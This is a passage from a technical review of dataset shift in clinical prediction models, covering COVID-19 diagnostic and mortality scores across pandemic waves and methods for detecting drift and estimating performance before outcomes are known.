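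Roland and colleagues also simulated routine use from June to December. Each month, they compared the model's AUROC with the previous month's, which a hospital might have used as a forecast. The forecast was too optimistic in most months, but the AUROC differed significantly from it only in December, when they report that the model did better than expected. The AUPRC differed significantly in November and December, when infections were rising fast.

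The loss was smaller for predicting death among infected patients. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.881 with random splits and 0.857 when tested on the last two months. That difference is about the size of the variation between random splits (a standard deviation of 0.021), and these models, too, were trained on fewer patients under the split by date.

The researchers report that giving recent samples more weight improved the predictions, although the numbers are only in the supplement, and they recommend frequent retraining. Weighting recent samples did not prevent the decline in Munich, but all the training data there predated the pandemic, while the recent samples in Linz came from the pandemic itself. Frequent retraining would also have added many more infections to the training data, because November and December supplied 2.7 times as many as the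 previous eight months. A gain from retraining would therefore not by itself prove that the relationship between blood results and infection had changed.

Variants probably do not explain most of the fall. The World Health Organization designated Alpha a variant of concern only in December 2020, the last month of the Linz data. Roland and colleagues mention mutations as one way the joint distribution can change, but they had no data on which variants their patients carried. Rising prevalence, a different mix of tested patients, the season and the small number of early infections are better-supported explanations.

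### Brazil before and during P.1

A much larger Brazilian study does cover the arrival of a new variant. In *Prediction of SARS-CoV-2-positivity from million-scale complete blood counts using machine learning*, Zuin, Araujo and colleagues (2022) used 809,254 complete blood counts (measurements of red cells, white cells and platelets) from a national laboratory company. They trained one model on data up to 26 June 2020 and another on data up to 30 September, then tracked both models' performance in seven-day windows until March 2021. Brazil's second wave began in November 2020, and the P.1 variant emerged at about the same time.

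The older model's AUROC fell, while the newer model's stayed above 0.90 for most of the period and peaked at 0.952. Zuin and colleagues offer several explanations. P.1 might affect the blood differently from earlier variants, or existing PCR tests might miss it, so that some infected patients were counted as negative. The prevalence of COVID-19 had also varied, and other infections had changed as Brazil relaxed its restrictions. The researchers say they could not test these explanations individually.

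The newer model's training data also ended before P.1 emerged, so neither model could have learned how the variant affects blood results. If P.1 had made infected patients' blood results look very different, both models should have performed worse. False negative PCR results should also have affected both models, because the researchers judged them against the same tests. The experiment therefore supports using recent data, but it does not show that retraining had adapted the model to the variant.

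Prevalence alone is also a weak explanation, because a pure label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged. In another experiment in the same paper, Zuin and colleagues tested a related model on data resampled to vary the share of infected people from 1% to 90%, and the AUROC stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 with no clear trend. But changes in prevalence may have coincided with changes in who came for a test, which could affect the AUROC.

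The amount of training data could explain much of the difference between the two models. The older model was trained on 11,386 positive blood counts and the newer one on 46,508, about four times as many. Training on more examples may give a model more dependable patterns, so that it performs better after later changes, including the arrival of P.1. To separate the effect of the data's age from that of its quantity, the researchers would have had to train the newer model on only 11,386 positive counts.

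Zuin and colleagues tested models that detect COVID-19 from blood counts on 2019 samples from people with influenza or other respiratory viruses, none of whom could have had COVID-19. A model trained only on pandemic data wrongly identified many of them as COVID-19 patients. Its training data came from a year with little influenza, so it treated general signs of a viral infection as signs of COVID-19. The distribution of blood counts among people without COVID-19, P(X|Y=0), had changed, which also changes the probability of COVID-19 given a blood count, P(Y|X).

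The researchers then trained separate models for COVID-19, three types of influenza and a group of other viruses, and combined their outputs in a final model. The final model gave nearly 90% of the 2019 patients a COVID-19 probability below 50%, and its AUROC on later patients was 0.917. Developers can rarely prepare for a conditional shift before it happens, but they could here because older records already contained the infections likely to return.

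A second Brazilian study used symptoms instead of blood tests. In *Evaluating Time Influence over Performance of Machine-Learning-Based Diagnosis*, Marques, Guedes and da Costa Abreu (2022) used official records of 652,498 people with severe respiratory illness in São Paulo state. Their model had 12 yes-or-no inputs, such as fever, cough and loss of smell. They retrained it every month from January 2020 to November 2021, either on the previous month's records alone or on all earlier records, and tested it on the next month's records.

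With monthly data alone, sensitivity dropped in October 2020 and recovered in November. Training on all earlier months smoothed out these changes. The researchers then used SHAP, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to see what had changed. Fever contributed most in October and fatigue in November, while loss of taste came second in both. They concluded that the symptoms of COVID-19 were changing as new variants emerged.

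The evidence for this is thin. The records do not include which variant each patient had, and accuracy was close to 50% for much of the period. The "negative" group consisted of patients with respiratory illness of unspecified cause, including some whose samples could not be collected or processed, so it probably contained people with COVID-19. SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs, and unreliable training labels can change how a model uses fever even when the disease has not changed.

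The change in sensitivity may also have a simpler cause. The model's baseline output, before adding any symptom's SHAP contribution, rose from 0.18 in October to 0.50 in November. At a fixed threshold, a model with a higher baseline flags more people and detects more infections, even if the symptoms are the same. Marques and colleagues recommend using sensitivity to detect changes in symptoms because mislabelled negatives do not affect it. But they would need to compare sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate, and the negative labels were too unreliable to estimate that rate.

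### One mortality score from the first wave to Omicron

Prognostic models avoid some of these problems because hospitals record deaths more reliably than negative COVID-19 diagnoses. The 4C Mortality Score is the most useful example because researchers have tested it in several waves. *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19* introduced it in 2020. The score awards up to 21 points for age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness, urea and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Its developers built it with data from 35,463 British patients admitted between February and May 2020, of whom 32.2% died, and tested it on 22,361 patients admitted in the following weeks, of whom 30.1% died.

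Knight, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19*, tested the score again on 76,588 patients at 306 British hospitals between August 2020 and February 2021, when Alpha became dominant. The AUROC was 0.78 overall and stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 every month. The calibration slope was 1.09, so the predicted risks were slightly too moderate.

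They also report calibration-in-the-large, which measures, on the log-odds scale, whether predictions are too high or too low overall. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk. The pooled value was 0.12, at which a predicted risk of 30% would correspond to a true risk of about 33%. The 95% confidence interval, from -0.01 to 0.25, just includes zero.

These results are surprising because care had changed considerably. In the second wave, 54% of patients received steroids, compared with 12% of the patients used to develop the score. Mortality had also fallen, from 30% in the first validation group to 25%. The paper's headline figure is 17.4%, but that leaves out 5,630 patients who died after ventilation or intensive care.

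The calibration result shows that most of this fall came from patients arriving with lower scores, which is a covariate shift. Knight and colleagues converted each score into a risk using the mortality of patients with that score in the first validation group. In the second wave, these risks were about right or slightly too low, so patients with a given score were no less likely to die than before.

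The steroids may still have had an effect. Knight and colleagues point out that Alpha may have been deadlier than earlier variants, which would have raised risks while steroids lowered them. Two conditional shifts in opposite directions can leave calibration almost unchanged. Researchers cannot distinguish this from no conditional shift if a validation study pools treated and untreated patients without identifying their variants.

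Calibration-in-the-large rose to 0.27 in December 2020, compared with a range of -0.06 to 0.14 in the other months. At 0.27, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of 36%. Alpha was spreading quickly in December, but it was even more common in January and February, when the gap between predicted and actual risk had closed. A deadlier variant would probably have caused a lasting error, so something specific to December, such as pressure on hospitals, may have contributed. Calibration-in-the-large varied more between regions than between months, from -0.15 to 0.41.

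By the time Omicron arrived, the 4C score was overestimating risk. In *Is the 4C Score Still a Valid Item to Predict In-Hospital Mortality*, De Vito, Colpani and colleagues (2023) applied it to 1,186 patients at an Italian university hospital between January and July 2022. For comparison, *External Validation of the 4C Mortality Score and the qSOFA* (Appel, Maier and colleagues, 2022) included 685 patients from a German research cohort, recruited at 34 hospitals from the Alpha to the Omicron period. The table gives the share of patients who died at each level of the score.

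| 4C score | Britain, August 2020 to February 2021 | Germany, November 2020 to March 2022 | Italy, January to July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 4–8 | 9.5% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 9–14 | 32.8% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| 15 or more | 63.9% | 49.5% | 41.7% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The score had the same AUROC in Italy as in Britain, but far fewer patients died at any given score. At the British rates, the Italian hospital would have had about 323 deaths, but it had 160. This closely resembles the effect of the hypothetical treatment that halved every risk and barely changed the AUROC. De Vito and colleagues conclude that the score still performs well and warn clinicians that its original mortality rates are too high. Both points are right, but a doctor who used those rates to tell a family the chance of survival would have given a figure that was far too low.

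Differences between the countries could explain part of the gap. De Vito and colleagues compare their results with those from Ontario, published in *External validation of the 4C mortality score among COVID-19 patients*. At the Ontario rates, about 270 of the Italian patients would have died, still far more than 160.

Appel and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for Alpha, 0.77 for Delta and 0.87 for Omicron. The lower value for Delta means little, because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the one for Omicron runs from 0.72 to 1. Their mortality figures are more informative. Patients with scores of 9 to 14 died about as rarely as those in Italy, although the German cohort also included Alpha and Delta patients. Either risks had already fallen before Omicron or the cohort included patients who were healthier than their scores suggested.

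### What vaccination and treatment explain

The Italian data allow a rough estimate of how much vaccination and antiviral drugs contributed. Of the 938 vaccinated patients, 11.9% died, compared with 19.4% of the 248 unvaccinated patients. If everyone had died at the unvaccinated rate, there would have been about 230 deaths, 70 more than actually occurred. That accounts for 70 of the 163 deaths that the British rates overpredict. The true contribution may be larger because vaccinated patients were probably older and had more illnesses, but the study does not report mortality by score and vaccination together.

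Early antiviral treatment explains less of the gap between expected and actual deaths. Patients who received it did better at most scores. Among those with 9 to 14 points, 9% of the treated patients died, compared with 16% of the untreated. But 858 of the 1,186 patients had no early antiviral treatment, and 137 of them died, whereas about 245 would have died at the British rates. That difference makes up two thirds of the whole gap, and the drugs cannot explain it. Doctors also chose whom to treat, so the difference between treated and untreated patients may not be entirely due to the drugs.

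The rest could come from Omicron itself, immunity after earlier infections, other improvements in care or a change in who counted as a COVID-19 patient. In the Italian study, 22% of patients had caught the virus in hospital, compared with 13% in the British one. Some of these hospital-infected patients may have been admitted for a serious illness, and others for a minor one that COVID-19 did little to worsen.

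Mortality also fell sharply in some hospitals before vaccines or Omicron. *Prognostic models for COVID-19 needed updating to warrant transportability* reports that 21.0% of patients at 12 hospitals in the New York area died within 28 days in the first wave, compared with 10.1% between September and December 2020. In four Dutch hospitals, the rate fell only from 10.8% to 10.0%. The fall in New York may therefore have had little to do with variants or vaccination.

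In Barcelona, the death rate held steady while the risk of death appears to have fallen for patients with similar inputs, as may also have happened in Munich. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* reports on 1,618 patients there during the first three waves. About 20% died within 45 days in each wave, but the average predicted risk rose from 18.1% in the first wave to 23.5% in the third because later patients were sicker according to their inputs. If the first wave's relationship between predictions and deaths had continued, about 26% of third-wave patients would have died, but 19.4% did. The AUROC fell from 0.837 to 0.789, a difference that could easily be chance, whereas the change in overall calibration was statistically significant (p = 0.016).

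Some shifts change risk unevenly across patients. In seven emergency departments in Colombia, *Validation of CURB-65, CRB-65, NEWS2, qSOFA, and 4C scores for predicting mortality* found that the 4C score overestimated risk for patients with intermediate and high scores but underestimated it for those with low scores. The researchers link this to steroids and vaccination. Steroids could explain the overestimation, because doctors give them to patients who are short of oxygen, and these patients tend to have higher scores. But steroids don't explain why patients with low scores died more often than predicted. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would correct the overestimation but worsen the underestimation.

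Studies that record vaccination show its effect more clearly. *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for hospital admission* tested a primary-care model that did not include vaccination as a predictor. Among patients infected two to thirteen weeks after a vaccine dose, the model predicted that 19% would need hospital care, but 13% did. This overestimate is consistent with vaccination lowering the risk for patients with the same symptoms and vital signs, but the group was too small for a firm conclusion.

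*External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms* reports that both models overestimated hospital admissions and deaths in Scotland, among unvaccinated as well as vaccinated people. Vaccination cannot directly explain the error among unvaccinated people. Recalibration corrected most of the predictions, but those for people aged 80 and over remained less accurate.

Developers can also add the missing information to the model. *Development of a prediction model for 30-day COVID-19 hospitalization and death* describes models for American veterans in the Omicron period whose 84 inputs include vaccinations and antiviral treatment. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.80 for hospital admission to 0.91 for death. Because vaccination is an input, a rise in vaccination becomes at least partly a covariate shift, as with the COVID-19 test in the earlier fever example. A new variant that changes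 the risk for vaccinated people would still cause a conditional shift.

### How to tell whether a variant was responsible

Comparing waves cannot isolate the effect of a variant, even when the difference between waves is large. In a multinational European cohort, *In-hospital mortality during the wild-type, alpha, delta, and omicron SARS-CoV-2 waves* found that 27% of patients aged 70 or over died within 28 days in the wild-type period, 22% in Alpha, 19% in Delta and 10% in Omicron. Vaccination and treatment also changed over those years, so the figures reflect their effects combined with those of the variants.

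Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that are in the records. *Changing character and waning impact of COVID-19 at a tertiary centre* found that the death rate at a Cape Town hospital was 57% lower during the Omicron wave than during the Delta wave, after adjustment for age, sex, HIV and other illnesses. But the hospital had no vaccination status for about half the patients, so the analysis could not separate the effect of a milder virus from that of a better protected population.

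A stronger design compares two variants during the weeks when both are circulating. Patients with either variant then have access to the same drugs, enter equally crowded hospitals and are tested under the same rules. Laboratories need to sequence the virus from each patient, because the date no longer identifies the variant. The records also need to include previous infections, treatment, and the number and dates of vaccine doses. The dates matter because protection can fade. In the Italian study, the median time since the last dose was 152 days for patients who died and 127 days for those who survived.

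In a hypothetical example, every patient in October has Delta, and 24% of those with a certain risk score die. In December, both variants are circulating, and at the same score 18% of Delta patients and 12% of Omicron patients die. By February, every patient has Omicron, and 12% of those with that score die. Someone comparing only October with February would attribute the whole fall of 12 percentage points to Omicron. In December, however, the difference between the variants is only 6 points, which can be attributed to the variant if the two groups have similar vaccination and treatment. The other 6 points are the fall in mortality among Delta patients between October and December, which must have another cause.

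A diagnostic model's performance on different variants should be compared using the same uninfected patients. If Zuin and colleagues had sequenced infections from January 2021, they could have calculated one AUROC for P.1 patients against those uninfected patients and another for patients with older variants. A lower AUROC for P.1 would have suggested that it affected the blood differently. Repeating negative PCR tests with a method known to detect P.1 would have shown how many infections the original tests had missed.

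Data from hospital patients can show whether a score remains calibrated for each variant, but not how dangerous a variant is for everyone who catches it, even when sequencing has identified each patient's variant. If Omicron is milder, fewer infected people need admission, and those who do may be unusually frail.

The design would also need about 555 patients with each variant, all with similar scores, vaccination and treatment, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 18% and 12% in the December example at the usual 5% significance level. The German study had 685 patients in total, across three variants and all score levels.

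## Detecting change before outcomes are known

A hospital has a patient's inputs as soon as its model computes a score, but the outcome comes later. The cancer model in Philadelphia predicts death within 180 days, so doctors there must wait six months to check today's predictions. Other outcomes take work to determine, because someone has to read the patient's chart or look at the X-ray again. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, consider it impractical to wait for a measured fall in performance before updating a model, since outcomes such as death arrive too late. Hospitals can monitor the inputs first, then calibration once they have outcomes.

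Monitoring inputs is useful even where staff check some outcomes. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that reviews 90 men and 10 women every month because nine in ten of its patients are men. If 8% of the men and 25% of the women have a false alert, the review correctly gives an overall rate of 9.7%. If women later make up nine in ten patients, the same review still gives 9.7%, but the true rate is 23.3%. Comparing the proportions of men and women among old and new patients would reveal the problem.

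### Comparing old and new patients

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one numerical input at a time. For age, for example, it compares the share of source patients and the share of target patients who are at or below each age. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of source patients but only 30% of target patients are 65 or younger, and the gap is smaller at every other age, the statistic is 0.10. For categories such as sex, a chi-square test compares the number of target patients in each category with the number expected from the source.

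If each input is tested separately, a model with many inputs needs many tests. The model that Subasri and colleagues studied has 91 inputs, so at the usual 5% significance level, four or five tests would raise a false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. Separate tests can also miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose half of all patients have a fever and half have a low white cell count, both before and after a change. If the patients with a fever used to be the same ones who had a low count, but now no patient has both signs, each input still has its old distribution and neither test detects the change.

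The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. It uses a kernel, a function that returns a similarity near 1 for two patients with almost identical inputs and near 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = (average similarity of two source patients) + (average similarity of two target patients) − 2 × (average similarity of a source patient and a target patient)

If the average similarity is 0.60 between two patients from the same population and 0.50 between two from different populations, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is twice the difference, or 0.20. With a suitable similarity function, or kernel, MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Chance differences between samples also produce values above zero, so the researcher shuffles the "source" and "target" labels among the patients many times and recalculates MMD² each time. The p-value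 is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

A domain classifier is a model trained on the pooled patients to predict from their inputs whether each one belongs to the source or the target population. An AUROC near 0.5 on held-out patients means that the classifier separates the two populations little better than chance, while an AUROC near 1 means that they hardly overlap. The classifier's most important inputs also suggest where to look for the cause. In the Linz data, inpatients were so much more common in 2020 than in 2019 that admission type alone would have given an AUROC of 0.64 for telling the years apart.

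Any of these comparisons can use the model's scores instead of its inputs. The alert counts from 24 American hospitals in the spring of 2020 were a simple version of this. Monitoring scores reduces 91 inputs, or a whole X-ray, to one or a few numbers, and it ignores changes in inputs the model hardly uses. But it misses changes that cancel out in the score and changes in anything that isn't an input, such as a COVID-19 test result in 2020.

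### Why large samples flag harmless changes

A p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the change. With 500 patients in each group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test reaches significance only if the largest gap is at least about 8.6 percentage points. That threshold falls to 1.9 points with 10,000 patients in each group and 0.6 points with 100,000. Patients always differ slightly from year to year, so a large health system that tests whole years against each other will find a significant difference in almost every input.

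In *CHEXSTRAY*, Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) found p-values noisy and inconsistent as a measure of similarity, and used the test statistics instead. Fernández-Narro and colleagues' software reports the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the share of men rises from 50% to 52%, this distance is about 0.02 however many patients there are. At 100,000 patients a year, a significance test would give overwhelming evidence of this shift, even though the shift is very small.

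The size of a shift still does not measure harm. If a hospital changes the format of an input that the model barely uses, the distance may be near 1, while a modest change in lactate testing could make many predictions inaccurate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, notes that shifts detected without outcome data may not affect overall performance. The tests on chest X-rays show that the size of a shift can be a very poor guide to its effect on performance.

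### Detectors on chest X-rays

Soin and colleagues built a monitor for a model that assigns ten labels, such as pneumonia, to chest X-rays. They adapted the model to images taken at a Spanish hospital up to the end of 2013 and tested the monitor on 11,509 images from 2014. The monitor compares new images with a reference set on recorded details such as age and camera view, a compressed numerical description of the image, and the model's scores. It then combines the test statistics, using weights, into a single number for how well the new images match the reference set.

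Soin and colleagues simulated several kinds of drift and report that this number agreed well with the model's measured AUROC. That agreement depends on which drifts are simulated, since a drift that degrades the images will affect both the number and the AUROC. The outcome labels also changed. In early 2014, the hospital's data began to switch from labels that software had extracted from written reports to labels assigned by radiologists. Such a switch can change the measured AUROC even when the images are the same, and a monitor of the images would not detect it. Soin and colleagues state that they assume a fixed relationship between images and diagnoses.

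Kore and colleagues tested three detectors on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 at a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model that detects 14 kinds of finding. One detector applied MMD to 512 numbers describing each image, another applied it to the model's 14 scores, and a third combined the two. In a rolling comparison of 500 older and 500 newer images, the combined detector picked up both the start and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

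The study rightly concludes that a steady AUROC is a poor sign that the data have stayed the same. A hospital manager could equally conclude that the detector had raised an alarm about a model that was working normally. Both readings are incomplete because the outcomes were labels that software extracted for findings such as lung opacity, and the spread of COVID-19 may have affected those labels too. A model can also keep detecting opacities as well as before while what they imply for the patient's treatment changes.

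The researchers then created artificial shifts by replacing part of the new sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector responded when 5% were replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients over 65 or inpatients. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference and worried that detectors might protect some groups less well than others. Part of the difference comes from how common each group already was. Young adults were only 6% of the original patients, so replacing 5% of the sample nearly doubled their share, to 10.7%. Patients over 65 were already 62%, so replacing 30% raised their share only to about 73%. This does not explain everything, because outpatients were rarer than inpatients, yet a shift towards them was harder to detect.

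Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers increased the share of men, the p-value fell below 0.05 only after they had replaced 40% of a sample of 4,000, and with samples of 500 it never fell below 0.1. For COVID-19, 500 images were enough to detect a change, so the pandemic must have changed the images or scores more than a large influx of men would. At the two studies' rates of usable images, collecting 4,000 would take about a month in Mississauga and four months at the Spanish hospital, and the first wave might be over by then.

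### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues ran the largest clinical test of such a detector on ordinary patient records, using data on 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network, predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. After comparing several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose one that applies MMD to the model's scores. They then tested it on real changes and used the recorded deaths to see how each one had affected the model's performance.

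| Change | Did the detector respond? | Reported change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Men versus women | No | Performance similar |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more so at younger ages | Performance varied by age |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No | Model transferred well |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes | −0.05 at age 65 and over, +0.07 in younger patients |
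| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No | None given |
| Different number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes | −0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| Different number of D-dimer tests at one hospital | Yes | −0.16 for digestive diseases |
| COVID-19, whole period | No | None given |
| COVID-19, April 2020 | Yes | See below |

(BNP is a hormone that rises in heart failure, and D-dimer is a marker of blood clotting.)

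The result for the two kinds of hospital depended on which was the source, even though MMD is symmetric, because the detector compared model scores and each direction used a different model. A model trained at academic hospitals gave similar scores at both kinds of hospital, but one trained at community hospitals did not. Whether the detector finds a shift therefore depends on the model as well as the patients.

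The same feature may explain why the detector did not respond to the new troponin test. The new test changes what a positive result means, but one result among 91 inputs may have had little influence on the scores. For COVID-19, the detector found no change when the researchers pooled the pandemic months, only when they moved a 14-day window through the data. Pooling can hide a short disturbance, as the yearly averages at the two German hospitals probably did.

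Frequent testing produces more false alarms. Subasri and colleagues ran the detector daily for 18 months, or about 550 days. If nothing changed in that time, one would expect alarms on about 27 days at a threshold of p < 0.05, and on five or six at the threshold of 0.01 that they eventually preferred.

The falls in AUROC are less certain than they look. Subasri and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.06 for most of them, but this measures only the variation between five training runs with different random starting values. It leaves out the uncertainty from having few patients, which can be large in a single disease group at a single hospital. The biggest falls also stand out partly because chance has exaggerated them. The overall finding that detected shifts often coincided with worse performance somewhere is more credible than any single figure.

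The study also tested remedies. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at community hospitals, by 0.05. Adding more community data when adjusting a model made it perform worse at academic hospitals.

For changes over time, the researchers used the detector to trigger model updates, which worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings were an interval of 120 days, training data from the previous 60 days, and 1,000 hospital stays for each test. Longer training made the model lose older patterns and overfit to recent patients. An alarm based on inputs can determine when to retrain, but retraining still needs recent outcomes, which is partly why the researchers used as much as 60 days of data.

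The study reports that triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. This figure is very unlikely to be correct, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1. The unchanged model would have averaged at most 0.56, yet the model's AUROC in the reported disease groups was between 0.75 and 0.87. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would make any gain look larger. The study supports updating after an alarm as a reasonable strategy but gives no usable estimate of the benefit.

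### Estimating performance from old outcomes

An alarm would be more useful if it came with an estimate of how well the model now performs. Under covariate shift, old outcomes can supply one. Write p(x) for the density of source patients at inputs x, and q(x) for the density of target patients. The importance weight, introduced earlier as a way to refit a model, is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The same weight can convert the model's average loss in the source into its average loss in the target:

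average target loss = Σ q(x) × loss at x = Σ p(x) × w(x) × loss at x

"Loss" can be any measure of error for one patient, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one. The second sum is an average over source patients, whose outcomes the hospital already has. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of patients under 80 and 20% of those aged 80 or over. Half the source patients are in each group, so the error rate there is 12.5%. In the target, 80% of patients are in the older group, so the weights are 0.4 for the younger group and 1.6 for the older one, and the estimated error rate is 17%.

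With many inputs, nobody can calculate the densities directly, but a domain classifier provides their ratio. If it gives a patient with inputs x a probability h(x) of coming from the target, then

w(x) = (number of source patients / number of target patients) × h(x) / (1 − h(x))

With 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, a patient with h(x) = 0.6 has a weight of (1,000/500) × (0.6/0.4) = 3. Patients like this one make up three times as large a share of the target group as of the source group.

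The calculation assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. If a new treatment has altered the risk of patients aged 80 or over and raised the error rate for them from 20% to 30%, the true error rate in the target is 25%. The estimate is still 17% because it uses only the old outcomes, and nothing in the calculation shows that the estimate is wrong.

Weighting also assumes overlap, meaning that the source data include patients like those in the target population. Suppose 10% of target patients have COVID-19 and no source patients do. The source data then contain no information about how often the model misclassifies patients with COVID-19. If the error rate among the other 90% of target patients is 17%, the overall rate could be anything from 15.3% to 25.3%. When a few source patients do resemble the new ones, the error rate can be estimated, but the estimate depends heavily on those few. If 10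 of 1,000 source patients have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of about 0.5, the weighted sample is about as informative as 40 equally weighted patients.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024; published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025) proposes PAPE, a less noisy way to use the same weights. PAPE first recalibrates the model's scores for the target population. In the earlier example, the model gave everyone aged 65 and over a risk of 10%, and recalibrating on the weighted source records would raise this to 14% for the older target population. PAPE then treats each new patient's recalibrated risk as a fractional outcome. An alert for a patient with a risk of 14% counts as 0.14 of a correct alert and 0.86 of a false one, and adding up these fractions gives the expected number of each.

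Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on American census data, with five prediction tasks in 50 states. They trained models on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated performance in blocks of 2,000 records from the next two years. They measured the error of each estimate in units of the sampling variation between such blocks. For the AUROC, the average error was 1.45 units when assuming no change, 1.06 with plain importance weighting and 0.99 with PAPE. Chance variation alone would produce about 0.8. Importance weighting therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and PAPE added a little more.

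Census records are an easier test than hospital records. They have few inputs, the population changes slowly, and census questions, unlike hospital tests, are not prompted by a person looking ill. Białek and colleagues say that the method works best with few inputs and fails under conditional shift. Three of the four researchers work for NannyML, a company that sells monitoring software. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) reported an earlier comparison on synthetic data in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. They found that a much simpler method, averaging the model's own confidence, often beat more complicated ones, and that the best choice depended heavily on the case.

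### When the source outcomes are incomplete

Importance weighting needs outcomes for the source patients, but hospitals often have them only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses this problem together with covariate shift by adding a second weight. If doctors tested only a quarter of the source patients with certain inputs, each tested patient also represents three untested ones and so counts four times. If one of these tested patients has an importance weight of 1.6, the combined weight is 1.6 × 4 = 6.4.

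Multiplying weights makes the estimate less stable, so the method combines them with a model that predicts each patient's loss from the inputs. The average predicted loss across all target patients gives a first estimate. This is corrected by adding the weighted average difference between actual and predicted losses among the tested source patients. These differences average out to zero if the loss model is right, even with poor weights, and the correction repairs the loss model's errors if the weights are right.

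Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital with a typical mix of patients and estimated its error at three others, where patients differed in age, race or ethnicity. In one experiment they kept the real inputs and simulated the outcomes so they could calculate the true error. Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. Its advantage in total error, which also counts random variation, was less clear. A method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, one that corrected only for missing outcomes did about as well at another, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

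They then used real outcomes, such as a raised BNP in the first 24 hours, and the estimates sometimes differed markedly. At two of the hospitals, the estimated error for BNP was much lower without the correction for covariate shift. The choice of method therefore matters, but these results can't show which method is right, because BNP is unknown for patients whose doctors never ordered the test.

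One of the method's assumptions is also doubtful in this setting. Among patients with the same inputs, the decision to test must be unrelated to the outcome. The inputs were demographic details, admission type and intensive care unit type, but doctors order a BNP test because a patient is breathless or has swollen legs, and those signs also make a high result more likely. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every estimator became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcome, and the same happened under conditional shift.

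### Estimating prevalence from the number of alerts

If label shift is a better description than covariate shift, the hospital can estimate how common the disease has become from the number of patients the model flags. Lipton and colleagues' method needs the model's sensitivity and specificity in the source and its flag rate in the target. Patients with the disease contribute true alerts and the others contribute false ones:

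flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and flags 31% of new patients. Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30

So 30% of the new patients have the disease. As a check, 80% of the 30% is 24%, and 10% of the other 70% is 7%, for a total of 31%. For a model with several possible diagnoses, the same calculation uses a table of how often the model assigns each diagnosis to patients with each disease, and inverting the table replaces the division.

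Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true prevalence as the samples grow, even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, as long as it flags people with and without the disease at different rates. But the estimate is very sensitive to chance when the model is weak. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. With the 33% sensitivity and 83% specificity of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, the same error would shift it by about 6 points.

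The method fails when the disease starts to look different. Suppose a new variant causes fewer of the signs the model relies on, and its sensitivity falls to 60%. If the model again flags 31% of patients, the true prevalence is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 42%. A hospital that still used the old sensitivity would calculate 30% and underestimate the outbreak. The return of influenza could cause the opposite error. If the sensitivity stayed at 80% but more uninfected people had similar signs, reducing the specificity to 80%, a flag rate of 31% would mean a prevalence of only 18%.

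The 31% figure alone can't distinguish these situations. Other features of the inputs sometimes can, since a new variant might produce combinations of signs that no mixture of the earlier sick and healthy patients could explain. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), for example, relaxes the assumption by allowing the outcome rate to change together with a few of the inputs, but the estimate depends on the change being confined to those few.

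### Identical inputs, different outcomes

All these methods use old inputs, old outcomes and new inputs. Two lines are enough to show that no such method can detect every conditional shift:

Last year: 1,000 patients with a fever, 200 of whom had sepsis.

This year: 1,000 patients with a fever, 50 of whom have sepsis.

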